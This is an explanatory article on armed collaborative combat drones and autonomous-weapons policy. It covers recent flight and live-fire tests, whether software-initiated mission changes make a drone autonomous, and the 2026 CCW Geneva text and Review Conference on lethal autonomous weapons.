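An FPV drone in Ukraine usually flies one short mission and does not come back, so it has few chances to change its task. Air forces are testing larger, jet-powered drones that carry missiles or bombs and take orders from the pilot of a crewed fighter or from an operator elsewhere. While patrolling a coast, such an aircraft might detect an unexpected radar and turn inland to look for it. If its software makes that turn without human approval, the aircraft has changed its own mission but has not yet selected a target.

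### The aircraft in late 2026

The US Air Force calls these drones Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) and is buying two types, the YFQ-42A Vengeance from General Atomics and the YFQ-44A Fury from Anduril. The YFQ-42A began flight tests in August 2025 and the YFQ-44A in October, and the Air Force awarded production contracts for both in June 2026 (Stassis, 2026, *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*). For fiscal 2027 the Air Force requested nearly $1 billion to buy the aircraft and $1.37 billion for further research and development. It plans a fleet of 1,000 and intends to have 500 ready for combat by 2032 (Stassis, 2026, *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*). Both types were still in testing at the end of November 2026.

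Boeing's Australian subsidiary developed the MQ-28 Ghost Bat for the Royal Australian Air Force. It first flew outside Australia in May 2026, off California, and later took part in the multinational exercise Valiant Shield, according to *Megtörtént a nagy áttörés az amerikai teszten* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio. The United States has not selected it for the CCA programme.

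The Turkish company Baykar is also testing weapons on its Kızılelma. On 11 July 2026, a production-model Kızılelma fired a supersonic missile at a target at sea from more than 120 kilometres away, according to Kabakcı (2026) in *Türkiye's Bayraktar KIZILELMA hits target in 1st live-fire test with JET-230 missile*. Later that month, the aircraft released guided munitions from its internal bay for the first time, according to the Turkish business newspaper Ekonomim in *KIZILELMA dahili mühimmat yuvasından ilk atış testlerini başarıyla tamamladı*.

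### Flight control, mission software and permission to fire

Flight control keeps the aircraft stable and turns an order such as "fly north-east at 9,000 metres" into movements of the engine and control surfaces. Mission software can give that order. It uses data from the aircraft's own sensors and from other aircraft to work out routes, tasks and where to point the sensors. Permission to release a weapon is separate and, in the American and Australian programmes, comes from a person.

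A test reported in February 2026 shows how the first two work together. General Atomics connected Sidekick, a mission program from Collins Aerospace, to the flight control system of a YFQ-42A. A person switched on the autonomy mode from a ground console and sent mission-level commands while the aircraft flew for more than four hours, according to Taylor, in *Semi-autonomous Collaborative Combat Aircraft flight conducted using mission autonomy software*. Sidekick generated the piloting commands needed to carry them out, according to the company's account in Oxford (2026), *Sidekick autonomy software guides YFQ-42A test mission for CCA program*. Neither Taylor nor Oxford reports that Sidekick took on a task the operator had not given it. The flight is therefore good evidence that software can carry out a mission, but not that it can safely change one.

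The connection between Sidekick and the aircraft follows a government-owned standard, which lets the Air Force put mission software from different companies on different aircraft. It has used the standard to install programs from Collins and Shield AI on its two CCA types. In a statement reproduced in Instapundit's blog post *SKYNET SMILES*, Colonel Timothy Helfrich, an Air Force official, said that the best algorithms could go onto any compliant aircraft "regardless of the vendor". Interchangeable software makes the aircraft harder to classify, because two identical-looking YFQ-42As might run different programs, one that follows orders closely and another that can take on new tasks. As with the Kargu, a classification is only meaningful for a particular software version.

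In early October 2026 the pilot of an F-22 fighter directed a YFQ-44A from the cockpit with "high-level directives", which the drone's software interpreted and carried out in real time through manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. How much the software decided depends on the directives, and the Air Force's announcement, as Stassis reports it, gives no example of one. An order to turn to a certain heading would leave almost nothing to interpret, while an order to clear the way for the F-22 would require the software to choose where to go, what to look for and in what sequence.

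A fighter pilot already has an aircraft to fly, and the earlier experiments on supervising several drones suggest that she would quickly run out of attention for them. Portfolio points out that if each drone needs someone on the ground to watch it constantly, the work has only moved from the cockpit to the control station. Developers can reduce that work by having the software request human input less often, and requests about the route or the next task are the easiest to drop.

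### A patrol that meets a new radar

Suppose a fighter pilot leads one armed drone along a coast, with orders to watch for enemy aircraft. The drone's receiver picks up an air-defence radar 100 kilometres inland, where her briefing showed none. The software identifies the signal by comparing it with a stored list. So far the drone has only detected and identified the radar, which the US directive allows a semi-autonomous weapon to do.

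The software then moves the patrol route further out to sea to keep the drone beyond the reach of the radar's missiles. Britain's current air doctrine could class the aircraft as autonomous at this point, even though no weapon is involved, the new route brings no new target within range, and the pilot would probably welcome the change. Under the same doctrine, the aircraft is automated if the software is only following a rule to stay 120 kilometres from any radar of that type.

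Next, the software compares continuing the patrol with finding the radar. It may offer the new task to the pilot, or switch to it and inform her. If it switches without asking, the drone's task, area and possible targets all change at once. The people who planned the patrol had studied the coast and may know nothing about the villages inland.

If the pilot approves the proposed turn inland, a person has changed the mission. If she vetoes it, the drone keeps patrolling the coast. If she is busy and doesn't answer, a drone that needs her approval stays on the coast, but one that can proceed unless she vetoes the change turns inland.

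She may also lose contact with the drone. Suppose jamming cuts the link from 14:02 to 14:08, and the software turns the drone inland as soon as the link fails. At 250 metres per second, the drone covers 90 kilometres in those six minutes, so it is only about ten kilometres from the radar when she regains contact. It has not fired, and she can still refuse an attack. But she had no practical way to stop the diversion, and she must now judge a target in a place she has not studied, perhaps while the radar's crew prepares to shoot the drone down.

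The table compares six designs for the same drone. In the first four, it attacks only what an operator has selected.

| What the drone does | US directive, 2023 | ICAO glossary | Dutch definition, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids the radar, and the pilot can countermand the new route | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous | Not autonomous |
| Offers to look for the radar and waits for approval | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous | Not autonomous |
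| Turns inland by itself while in contact | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous | Not autonomous |
| Turns inland while out of contact | Semi-autonomous | Autonomous operation | Not autonomous |
| Selects the radar and attacks unless the pilot vetoes it | Operator-supervised autonomous | Not autonomous | Not autonomous |
| Selects the radar and attacks while out of contact | Autonomous | Autonomous operation | Autonomous, if the commander expected to have no way to stop it |

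The drone's US class changes only when the drone can attack a target that no operator has selected, so the flight inland does not change its class.

Under the ICAO glossary, the drone that turns inland without a link is operating autonomously, even if it is unarmed. The drone that attacks unless a human objects is not operating autonomously as long as its link to that human works. If that link is lost, the drone could also fall outside China's class of acceptable weapons.

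### Mock combat with safety pilots aboard

The most demanding tests of software that flies a fighter used a crewed aircraft, the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 that belongs to the US Air Force's Test Pilot School. In 2023 software flew it in mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, as part of DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme. The two aircraft came within about 600 metres of each other during 21 test flights, according to *X-62 VISTA điều khiển bằng AI thực hiện thành công 27 vụ*, an article on the Vietnamese news site Soha. Test pilots aboard the X-62A monitored the software and could switch it off and take over at any time.

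The software chose turns and climbs, often the hardest part of a dogfight for a human, but the testers had already chosen the opponent.

In April 2026 the X-62A made 27 interceptions of a crewed T-38 jet in eight flights, according to El Cronista's *US Armed Forces adapted the X-62A fighter jet with AI*. Its software used live data from an infrared sensor. New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* explains that such tests usually rely on simulated sensor data, which is cleaner than real data. A safety pilot was aboard, and the testers supplied the target, so the software had to reach the T-38 but did not have to distinguish it from an airliner. The count of 27 comes from Lockheed Martin, whose engineers developed the software, and a success rate can't be calculated from it without the number of failed attempts.

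The X-62A trials provide more evidence about autonomous flying than about human override. The safety pilot on board feels every manoeuvre, needs no radio link and can take the controls within moments. A pilot supervising a drone from another aircraft has none of these advantages, so the X-62A's safety record can't show that such a pilot would intervene in time.

### Who chose the target in the weapons tests

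*Turkey's Kızılelma combat drone hits test target in all-Turkish setup* (Yaylali, 2025) dates Kızılelma's first hit on an aerial target beyond visual range to 29 November 2025. Kabakcı writes that the drone's radar "designated" the target aircraft, which a Turkish-made missile then destroyed. A radar ordinarily designates a target by giving the missile the target's position. Either a person using a screen or software may have picked the target first. Kabakcı does not mention an operator, so the test could fit either a semi-autonomous or an autonomous design.

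The Ghost Bat's first missile shot, over the Woomera range in Australia in December 2025, is better documented. The drone flew with an F/A-18F fighter and an E-7A, an aircraft that carries a large radar and directs others. According to Ekonomim's *MQ-28 Ghost Bat ilk hava-hava füze testini başarıyla tamamladı*, an operator aboard the E-7A took control of the Ghost Bat after take-off. The F/A-18F then detected the target, a jet-powered drone, and sent the information to the other aircraft. The Ghost Bat changed position, received permission to engage and shot the target down with an AIM-120, an American air-to-air missile.

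People thus remained in control of the attack, and the Ghost Bat did not find the target itself. Ekonomim does not specify whether the operator ordered the aircraft into its new position or the mission software moved it there in response to the F/A-18F's data. A mission change would have happened at this step.

The Ghost Bat dropped its first bomb in a California test reported around the start of December 2026. Boeing said the aircraft took off autonomously and moved into position while making itself harder for simulated threats to detect, according to UA.News' *Boeing Ghost Bat drone drops bomb in US for first time*. An operator on the ground then authorised the strike. The target was already designated, and Portfolio notes that this type of bomb is meant for fixed targets. The software therefore probably chose how to approach a known place, a smaller change to the mission than choosing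 a new place to attack. Boeing did not disclose whether the bomb hit.

The YFQ-44A fired its first missile in a test announced on 15 July 2026. The missile was an inert AIM-120 and the target existed only as data, so the test showed that the aircraft and missile could work together but not that they could find an enemy. *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026) reported on 30 November that the YFQ-42A had followed with a shot from its internal weapons bay. It also fired at a digital target (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition from internal weapons*).

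| Test | Who chose the target | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| X-62A dogfights, 2023 | The testers | Sat aboard, able to take over |
| Kızılelma missile, November 2025 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Ghost Bat missile, December 2025 | People, it appears, after the F/A-18F detected it | Controlled the drone from the E-7A and gave permission to engage |
| YFQ-42A with Sidekick, February 2026 | No attack reported | Sent mission-level commands from the ground |
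| X-62A interceptions, April 2026 | The testers | Sat aboard, able to take over |
| YFQ-44A missile, July 2026 | The testers, who used a digital target | Decided on the release |
| YFQ-44A with an F-22, October 2026 | Not reported | Gave directives from the cockpit |
| YFQ-42A missile, November 2026 | The testers, who used a digital target | Gave the commands, under the programme's rule on human release |
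| Ghost Bat bomb, reported December 2026 | Apparently the test team | Authorised the strike from the ground |

None of these accounts reports that software chose one target over another. They also don't describe how the mission software would handle a new task while the aircraft was out of contact, which is the hardest case in the hypothetical patrol.

### "Within pilot-defined parameters"

The Air Force promises that its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) "will not autonomously employ weapons". Only a human operator decides whether to release a weapon, and that operator keeps command of the aircraft at all times, according to DVIDS's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (2026), the official release on the July test. In the same release, General Dale White, who manages the programme, says the aircraft can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously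 within pilot-defined parameters".

The two statements are compatible if the pilot first picks a particular enemy aircraft and approves the shot. Software could then fly the drone into range, pass the target's position to the missile and choose the moment of launch. The US directive lets a semi-autonomous weapon do all of this.

But "parameters" could also mean an area, a type of target and a time limit. A pilot might allow the drone to shoot at any aircraft of a certain type in one block of sky for the next ten minutes. The pilot would have decided to use force, but the drone would select the aircraft, which would make it an autonomous weapon under the directive. The rest of the press release favours the narrower meaning, because if only a human decides whether to fire each missile, that person would have to know its target. The Air Force could remove the doubt by publishing what a pilot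 can set.

The promise of command "at all times" is hard to take literally, since an enemy can jam the link. It makes more sense as a rule that the drone will not fire without a human decision. Such a rule would keep the drone from attacking while out of contact, but not from flying somewhere else.

### Whether a change of mission counts

On the narrow view, only selecting and engaging targets makes a weapon autonomous, so an aircraft that replans freely but never fires without a person's permission is not an autonomous weapon. The US directive's definitions follow this view. It is fairly easy to test, because engineers can check whether a drone will fire at an object that nobody has selected. They would struggle to say how large a detour must be to count as a new mission. If every new route counted, an armed drone that flew around a storm would be an autonomous weapon. The narrow view also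 focuses on the moment when people can get killed. A drone that moves and then waits has attacked no one, and the pilot can send it back.

On the broad view, moving an armed aircraft to a new area or giving it a new set of targets largely determines what it will attack. Suppose twelve possible targets are spread across three areas, and the software sends the drone to the area with five of them. The pilot looks at those five and approves an attack on one, but the software has already ruled out the other seven, which she never saw. Sari's account of target selection as a gradual narrowing gives this view some support, because the software has taken over one of the early stages. So does the CSIS proposal that the revised US definition cover the whole chain of software leading to an attack.

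A drone's change of course can also do harm before anyone fires. An armed drone that turns towards an air-defence radar looks like an attacker to the radar's crew. If they open fire, the fighter pilot has to choose between losing the drone and letting it shoot back, even though she might not have wanted to start the fight.

Software that sends a drone to a different area narrows the possible targets, but that is not the same as selecting one. Human controllers routinely send pilots to one area instead of another, and nobody would say that the controller selected the lorry a pilot later found there. If software takes the controller's place, the pilot still selects the lorry, provided she has a clear picture of it and enough time to refuse. If she approves whatever the software shows her, the choice is hardly hers, but that would be just as true if the drone had stayed in its original area.

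The broad view is more convincing when the pilot has given permission in advance. Suppose she allows the drone to attack any active radar of one type over empty desert for twenty minutes. Under the US directive, that drone is already autonomous. If its software then extends the search to a valley with a town in it, the drone's classification stays the same, but it is no longer restricted to the empty area that made her permission reasonable.

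A mission change can mean that the conditions under which a person agreed to an attack no longer hold, though it does not by itself make the aircraft an autonomous weapon. One remedy would be to limit each permission to the area, target set and period the pilot approved, and to cancel it when the aircraft goes beyond any of them. The text that government experts agreed on in Geneva in 2026 also includes a measure on changes to mission parameters.

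Software can enforce some of these limits. In April 2026 the Test Pilot School tested rules on the X-62A that keep an autonomous aircraft within limits set by its users, according to *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, an Air Force release on EIN Presswire. A boundary on a map is easy to turn into such a rule, but a limit on the target set is harder to enforce because it works only if the software identifies objects correctly.

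A drone that has to stay in its area until the pilot answers will sometimes let a mobile radar escape. This would happen most often under jamming, when these aircraft are supposed to be most useful. The drone could still make detours without approval if they brought no new targets within reach, so it would not have to fly into the radar's range while it waited.

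## The text agreed in Geneva in 2026

National definitions differ on whether a drone with a stop button can count as autonomous. On 4 September 2026, the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) agreed on a shared description of a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS). The most natural reading is that a stop button does not affect whether a drone fits this description. The GGE decides by consensus, so the United States, Russia and China all had to accept the wording. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called the agreement a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

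The group's mandate, as the UN (2025) restates it, was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Governments were writing the contents of an agreement before deciding whether it would be binding. The group's Dutch chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told a preparatory meeting a week later that the group had met formally for 30 days over three years (UN transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists four drafts from December 2025 to 3 September 2026. The UN produces its meeting transcripts by speech recognition and does not treat them as official records, so single words quoted from them may be wrong.

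### Paragraph 25, phrase by phrase

The December draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described a LAWS as a "functionally integrated combination" of at least one weapon and other technical parts that can identify, select and engage a target without needing a human operator to intervene "in the execution of these tasks". Paragraph 25 of the final report keeps this description but replaces "can" with "is capable of".

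The opening phrase allows a LAWS to be more than one machine. Suppose a scout drone finds three lorries, a computer on the ground chooses one, and a second drone receives its position and dives, all without a person's involvement. The three machines do the whole job only in combination. According to the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the transcript of a debate in the final week, the United States wanted different words for "functionally integrated". New Zealand was willing to change them as long as the parts still worked together to perform the three tasks. This matters for unmanned aircraft because the software that picks a target may run in the control station or aboard another aircraft.

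Shortly before the group adopted its report, the chair read out his understanding of the words "is capable of". According to the UN transcript, he said that they apply to everything that follows them, and that a system's classification does not depend on its design purpose or main function. The group had considered and rejected proposals to take these into account. A Kargu-2 with a search mode would therefore be a LAWS even if every crew left that mode off. So would a munition whose software can choose a target but whose manual assigns that choice to the crew, although the US directive may class that munition as semi-autonomous.

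Britain objected in 2024 to definitions based on "underlying system potential", but it joined the consensus and welcomed the report. It may have found such wording easier to accept because the text creates no legal obligations.

The definition joins "identify, select and engage" with "and", so a system must be able to do all three to count as a LAWS. A drone that marks five vehicles on a screen and attacks the one its operator chooses can identify and engage, but not select, so it falls outside the definition. The ICRC (2026) defines autonomous weapons only by their ability to select and engage. Adding "identify" rarely makes a difference, because a weapon that picks out a tank with its camera has to recognise the tank first. But a government could argue that a munition that dives on any heat source identifies nothing and is therefore not a LAWS.

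The words "in the execution of these tasks" limit what counts as intervention. Someone always launches the weapon, and someone usually programs its search area, but they do so before the weapon identifies anything. Their decisions therefore do not exclude it from the category.

Governments also argued about the word "lethal". Panama objected that the term has no basis in the law of war, which protects civilians from injury as well as death. South Korea wanted to add "with lethal force" to the main sentence. Under sub-paragraph B of the December draft, a weapon remains a LAWS even when a particular use only injures people or destroys objects. The chair kept that sub-paragraph and said that "is capable of" also applies to "the manner of engagement". This fits New Zealand's suggestion that "lethal" should refer to what a system can do. Harpy, for example, attacks radars, but its warhead can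 kill the people operating them.

### A drone with an unused veto

The tank-hunting drone in the earlier example shows its operator a picture and attacks after twenty seconds unless she stops it. If she does nothing, it finds, selects and hits a tank without her. The description of a LAWS in the December draft has no condition about stop buttons, and the chair mentioned none in September. The drone is therefore a LAWS even when she stops an attack, because it could have completed the attack without her. It is also an autonomous weapon under the US directive.

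A supervised drone that attacks unless its operator stops it falls within the category, because the paragraph's test is what the system can do without a person. A government that wanted to exclude such drones might argue that an operator who studies the picture and lets the attack go ahead has intervened, since her decision may be as careful as a decision to approve. But the drone would have attacked even if she had left the room. Only a design that cannot attack until someone approves falls outside the category.

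The agreed description differs greatly from the definitions that the Netherlands and China had proposed earlier, which required that the weapon be impossible to stop. Both countries nevertheless joined the consensus. They did not have to give up their views permanently, because sub-paragraph C of the December draft allows later changes to the description and the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems". Turkey cited the same sub-paragraph when it accepted the final text. A government could use it to ask for an exception for ship-defence guns, or for any weapon that a person can stop.

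### Preset targets and specific groups

Before launching a loitering munition, a crew usually specifies the kind of target it should look for. Under sub-paragraph A of the December draft, a weapon still counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) even if a human operator sets its target parameters. The definition therefore covers Harpy, although people choose the area it searches and the type of radar it attacks.

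Later drafts added a second sentence with an exception for a "specific group of targets" that people have chosen. Germany mentioned fire-and-forget weapons in the debate on this exception. Few governments wanted to call every homing missile a LAWS, but several feared that the exception would cover much more than missiles.

Bangladesh argued that a "specific group of targets" could be a broad category within which the machine itself finds individual targets. It preferred "a group of specific targets", because a human would then have determined each one. Panama and Colombia agreed, and both credited the idea to the ICRC. Spain and South Korea were content with the chair's word order.

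The chair kept the phrase and explained that a specific group is one that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have determined, such as a particular formation. If people only name a class of targets and the system determines which objects in that class to attack, the weapon remains a LAWS. The US directive makes the same distinction, which its 2023 version made explicit with nearly the same example.

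Ireland worried that an operator's original assessment becomes less reliable the longer a weapon flies and the farther it goes. Brazil had proposed wording to deal with this, which Panama described as a reference to the moment and circumstances of the attack. The chair's explanation contains no time limit, so it does not help with the earlier case of the four scouted tanks, which may leave the bridge before the missile arrives.

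The capability test partly closes this gap. A munition that cannot tell the scouted tanks from others, and will attack whichever it meets, is capable of selecting a target that nobody chose. On the chair's own reading, it should count as a LAWS whatever its crew intended. But this argument seems too broad, because it would also cover many homing missiles, which could hit the wrong tank after a long enough flight.

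No delegation objected when the chair invited comments on his explanation. The explanation is good evidence of what the group meant, though a government that finds it inconvenient may point out that he gave it orally and that it isn't in the text.

### Override and mission change as safeguards

The December draft lists five measures for controlling a weapon once it counts as a LAWS, and introduces them with "should". Two of them concern human override (stopping the weapon) and mission changes (changing its task).

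Under the draft, states should ensure that people can deactivate a LAWS "in a timely manner" and/or that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. Because of the "and/or", a munition that accepts no commands but blows itself up after twenty minutes would comply, even though nobody could stop it during those twenty minutes. Self-destruction keeps a lost weapon from harming someone the next day, but it would not protect refugees who reach the only radar in the area twelve minutes after launch. The draft would therefore have allowed excluded override. It also sets no limit in seconds for "timely", so the word does little to prevent impractical override.

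The closing statements reveal little about what happened to this measure. Turkey did not mention it, and the chair did not single it out when he presented the report. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) did not list it among the deletions it criticised. The measure probably survived in some form, since campaigners would have had good reason to protest its removal.

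Under the December text, states were to ensure that a LAWS could not "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning during the flight. Turkey's statement shows that paragraph 36(d) of the final text has a provision on mission parameters. According to the UN transcript for 3 September, the chair had replaced vague words such as "substantially" with "material" throughout the draft. He mentioned this while explaining what seems to be the same provision, so the test is now probably whether a change is material. A new search area with a town in it would presumably be material, but a detour around a storm would not.

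Turkey stated for the record that it understands 36(d) as leaving room for autonomous functions "within mission parameters previously authorized by a human being", including self-protection and navigation. Taken literally, this is reasonable, because a drone that stays within its parameters has not modified them. But the provision then restricts very little if the parameters are wide. A pilot who authorises operations "in the northern sector", rather than only a patrol along the coast, may also have authorised a search of the villages inland. Most of the restriction then has to come from the draft's separate measure on limiting target types, duration, area and number of attacks.

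A larger gap is that these measures apply only to LAWS. The fighter pilot's drone in the earlier example turns inland by itself to look for a radar, but cannot fire until she approves. Because it cannot select and engage a target without her, it is not a LAWS, and the safeguard against mission changes does not cover it. The table applies paragraph 25 and the December version of the safeguards to several aircraft.

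| Aircraft | A LAWS? | What the safeguards ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that finishes an attack on a lorry its pilot marked | No, if it can attack only that lorry | Nothing |
| Drone that picks a tank and gives its operator a veto | Yes | A stop order that works in time, or a self-destruct mechanism |
| Harpy, without recall | Yes | A mechanism that destroys or disables it, and limits on area and time |
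| Fighter's drone that changes its mission but needs approval to fire | No | Nothing |
| The same drone, able to attack any radar of one type by itself | Yes | All of the above, and no significant change of mission without a person |

A government that regards unapproved mission changes as dangerous in themselves would have to regulate them separately.

### Human judgement and control

The safeguards serve a general standard that the December draft called "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to the draft, states need this judgement and control to ensure that the use and effects of a LAWS comply with international law. "Context-appropriate" means that the amount and timing of human judgement and control can differ by weapon and place.

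In 2025 the chair asked delegations about the hardest point, which was whether people must always exercise judgement and control while the system selects and engages its target, or could sometimes do so indirectly, before it does either. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* reproduces the question. A munition that nobody can contact after launch would never meet the stricter standard, but it might meet the looser one over an empty desert, where a commander can set narrow limits and be fairly sure what is inside them.

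The draft favours the second answer. It lets states meet the standard partly by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, all of which a commander can set before launch. The idea resembles the "appropriate levels of human judgment" in the US directive, and compliance is just as hard for outsiders to check.

In the final week the phrase became "control and human judgment". The new word order matters a little because "human" no longer applies to both nouns, so a government could argue that an automatic limit on the search area is enough control. According to the UN transcript, Greece preferred the original but accepted the change because the text made clear that humans exercise the control.

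Turkey added that these words create no legal standard beyond existing law and do not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. Russia called human control important but wanted states to choose its "forms and methods". If each state may choose, Russia can keep counting a weapon as under human control because somebody set its parameters, while Ukraine can require a person to verify each target, and both can claim to follow the text.

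### What governments removed

Human Rights Watch blamed "certain states, including Russia and the United States" for weakening widely supported provisions. By its account, the final version drops references to:

- design and development
- ethical considerations
- international law other than the law of war
- predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability

Austria complained at the preparatory meeting of fundamental last-minute changes from "a few delegations", which it did not name.

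The removal of design from the text is probably the biggest loss for human override. The December draft required states to take its rules into account in design and development as well as use. A munition can be recalled only if the manufacturer gave it a receiver, and a commander in the field cannot add one. The agreed text still has a paragraph on legal reviews, in which governments examine whether they could lawfully use a weapon, so before an army buys a munition, lawyers may still ask whether it can be recalled.

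A duty to make weapons traceable would have helped with cases like the one in Libya by giving armies a reason to keep flight logs, though not necessarily to publish them.

The narrower legal scope is harder to assess. The law of war applies only in armed conflict, so a text limited to it has little bearing on a police force that buys an armed drone. When presenting the report, the chair used a slightly wider phrase, "international law applicable in armed conflict", which could include some human rights law.

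The chair himself removed another paragraph on 3 September. Under its December wording, states "shall refrain" from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring a LAWS that they cannot use lawfully. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it is treaty language. The chair thought "should" would weaken states' existing obligations, so he preferred to drop the paragraph and leave the matter to later negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion but did not block the text over it.

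Nearly everyone had to make concessions to reach a compromise. Switzerland called the 3 September draft "a minimum substantive basis" and warned against diluting it further. It wanted the text to keep a two-tier approach, which prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. France reminded the others that they were not writing a treaty and could refine the elements later.

### Whether existing law is enough

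Russia holds that the law of war already applies in full to weapons with AI. At the preparatory meeting, its delegate said there was no convincing argument for extra restrictions and claimed that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm war does. The United States also opposes a binding instrument. Turkey does not want the group's work to be a basis for a binding instrument or a step towards one.

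Parts of the 2026 text add little because they repeat existing law for autonomous weapons. It has long been illegal to attack civilians or to use a weapon that cannot distinguish them from soldiers. Turkey accepted the word "must" in several paragraphs because it took them to restate duties that states already have.

The argument is much weaker when applied to human control. Lawyers who apply the same treaty disagree about what a crew must verify at launch and whether it must keep the power to cancel an attack, as the disputes over Harpy showed. Austria warned in September that a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine the law. A new agreement could settle these questions, but the 2026 text mostly leaves them open.

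Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the ICRC wants a binding ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restrictions on the others. The ban on targeting people would go beyond existing law, under which enemy soldiers are lawful targets. It would apply to a Kargu-2 set to search for people but not to a Harpy set to search for radars, even if nobody could recall either drone.

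Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, has a similar position. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the coalition would ban autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control. In its statement to the March session, *Box IV* (2026), it asked the group to turn its text into a legally binding instrument.

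Bangladesh's delegate argued for acting early, saying that states limit weapons when doing so serves their security better than keeping them, and that delay lets technology overtake what governments have already agreed. The same reasoning helps explain the opposition, since a country that expects to be ahead in autonomous weapons has less to gain from a limit than one that expects to face them.

### The General Assembly vote and the Review Conference

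By the summer of 2026 many governments were ready to negotiate. Brazil had delivered the *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) on behalf of 39 CCW parties, with three observer states in support. A year later Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states willing to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, including 66 of the 128 CCW parties.

Support in the UN General Assembly was wider still. In November 2025 its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, backed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). In October 2026, 163 states voted in favour of a new resolution, according to the headline of Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The ICRC described the new resolution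 as a call to negotiate an instrument. Between these two committee votes, the full Assembly voted 164 to 6 for *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). More states usually vote in the full Assembly than in the committee, so the drop from 164 to 163 does not show that support fell.

These majorities had limited influence in Geneva, where a single party can block a decision. The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met from 16 to 20 November 2026 to decide what to do with the experts' text. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed opening negotiations, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press story. Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reported that around 100 countries favoured binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed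 them.

The conference overran its last day and ended after four in the morning on Saturday, 21 November. Russian objections to the rules of procedure had forced some formal meetings to be cancelled, and diplomats told Reuters that they had argued for hours over a handful of words. Julien Thoeni, the conference's Swiss president, explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* that some delegations refused to have one of those words, "negotiate", in the mandate. They accepted another verb instead, which the Associated Press reports as "elaborate" and Yeni Şafak as "develop".

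The new mandate gives a group of governmental experts two years to develop an instrument. The group will also recommend the instrument's legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol to the CCW. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. She acknowledged that Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted governments to conclude one by the end of 2026.

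Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. A diplomat from a country that supports new law told Reuters that the outcome was disappointing "but could have been much worse". That assessment seems fair, because this mandate commits governments to producing an instrument, whereas the previous two let them keep discussing elements. However, a non-binding declaration would meet that commitment.

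Some observers and former military officials think states should consider a process outside the CCW, where no single country could stop them. Governments did this for anti-personnel mines in 1997. The United States, Russia and China have not joined that treaty, and a separate treaty on autonomous weapons might well lack them too. If the talks stay in the CCW, all three will have a say in the result, and any of them can block a binding protocol in 2028.
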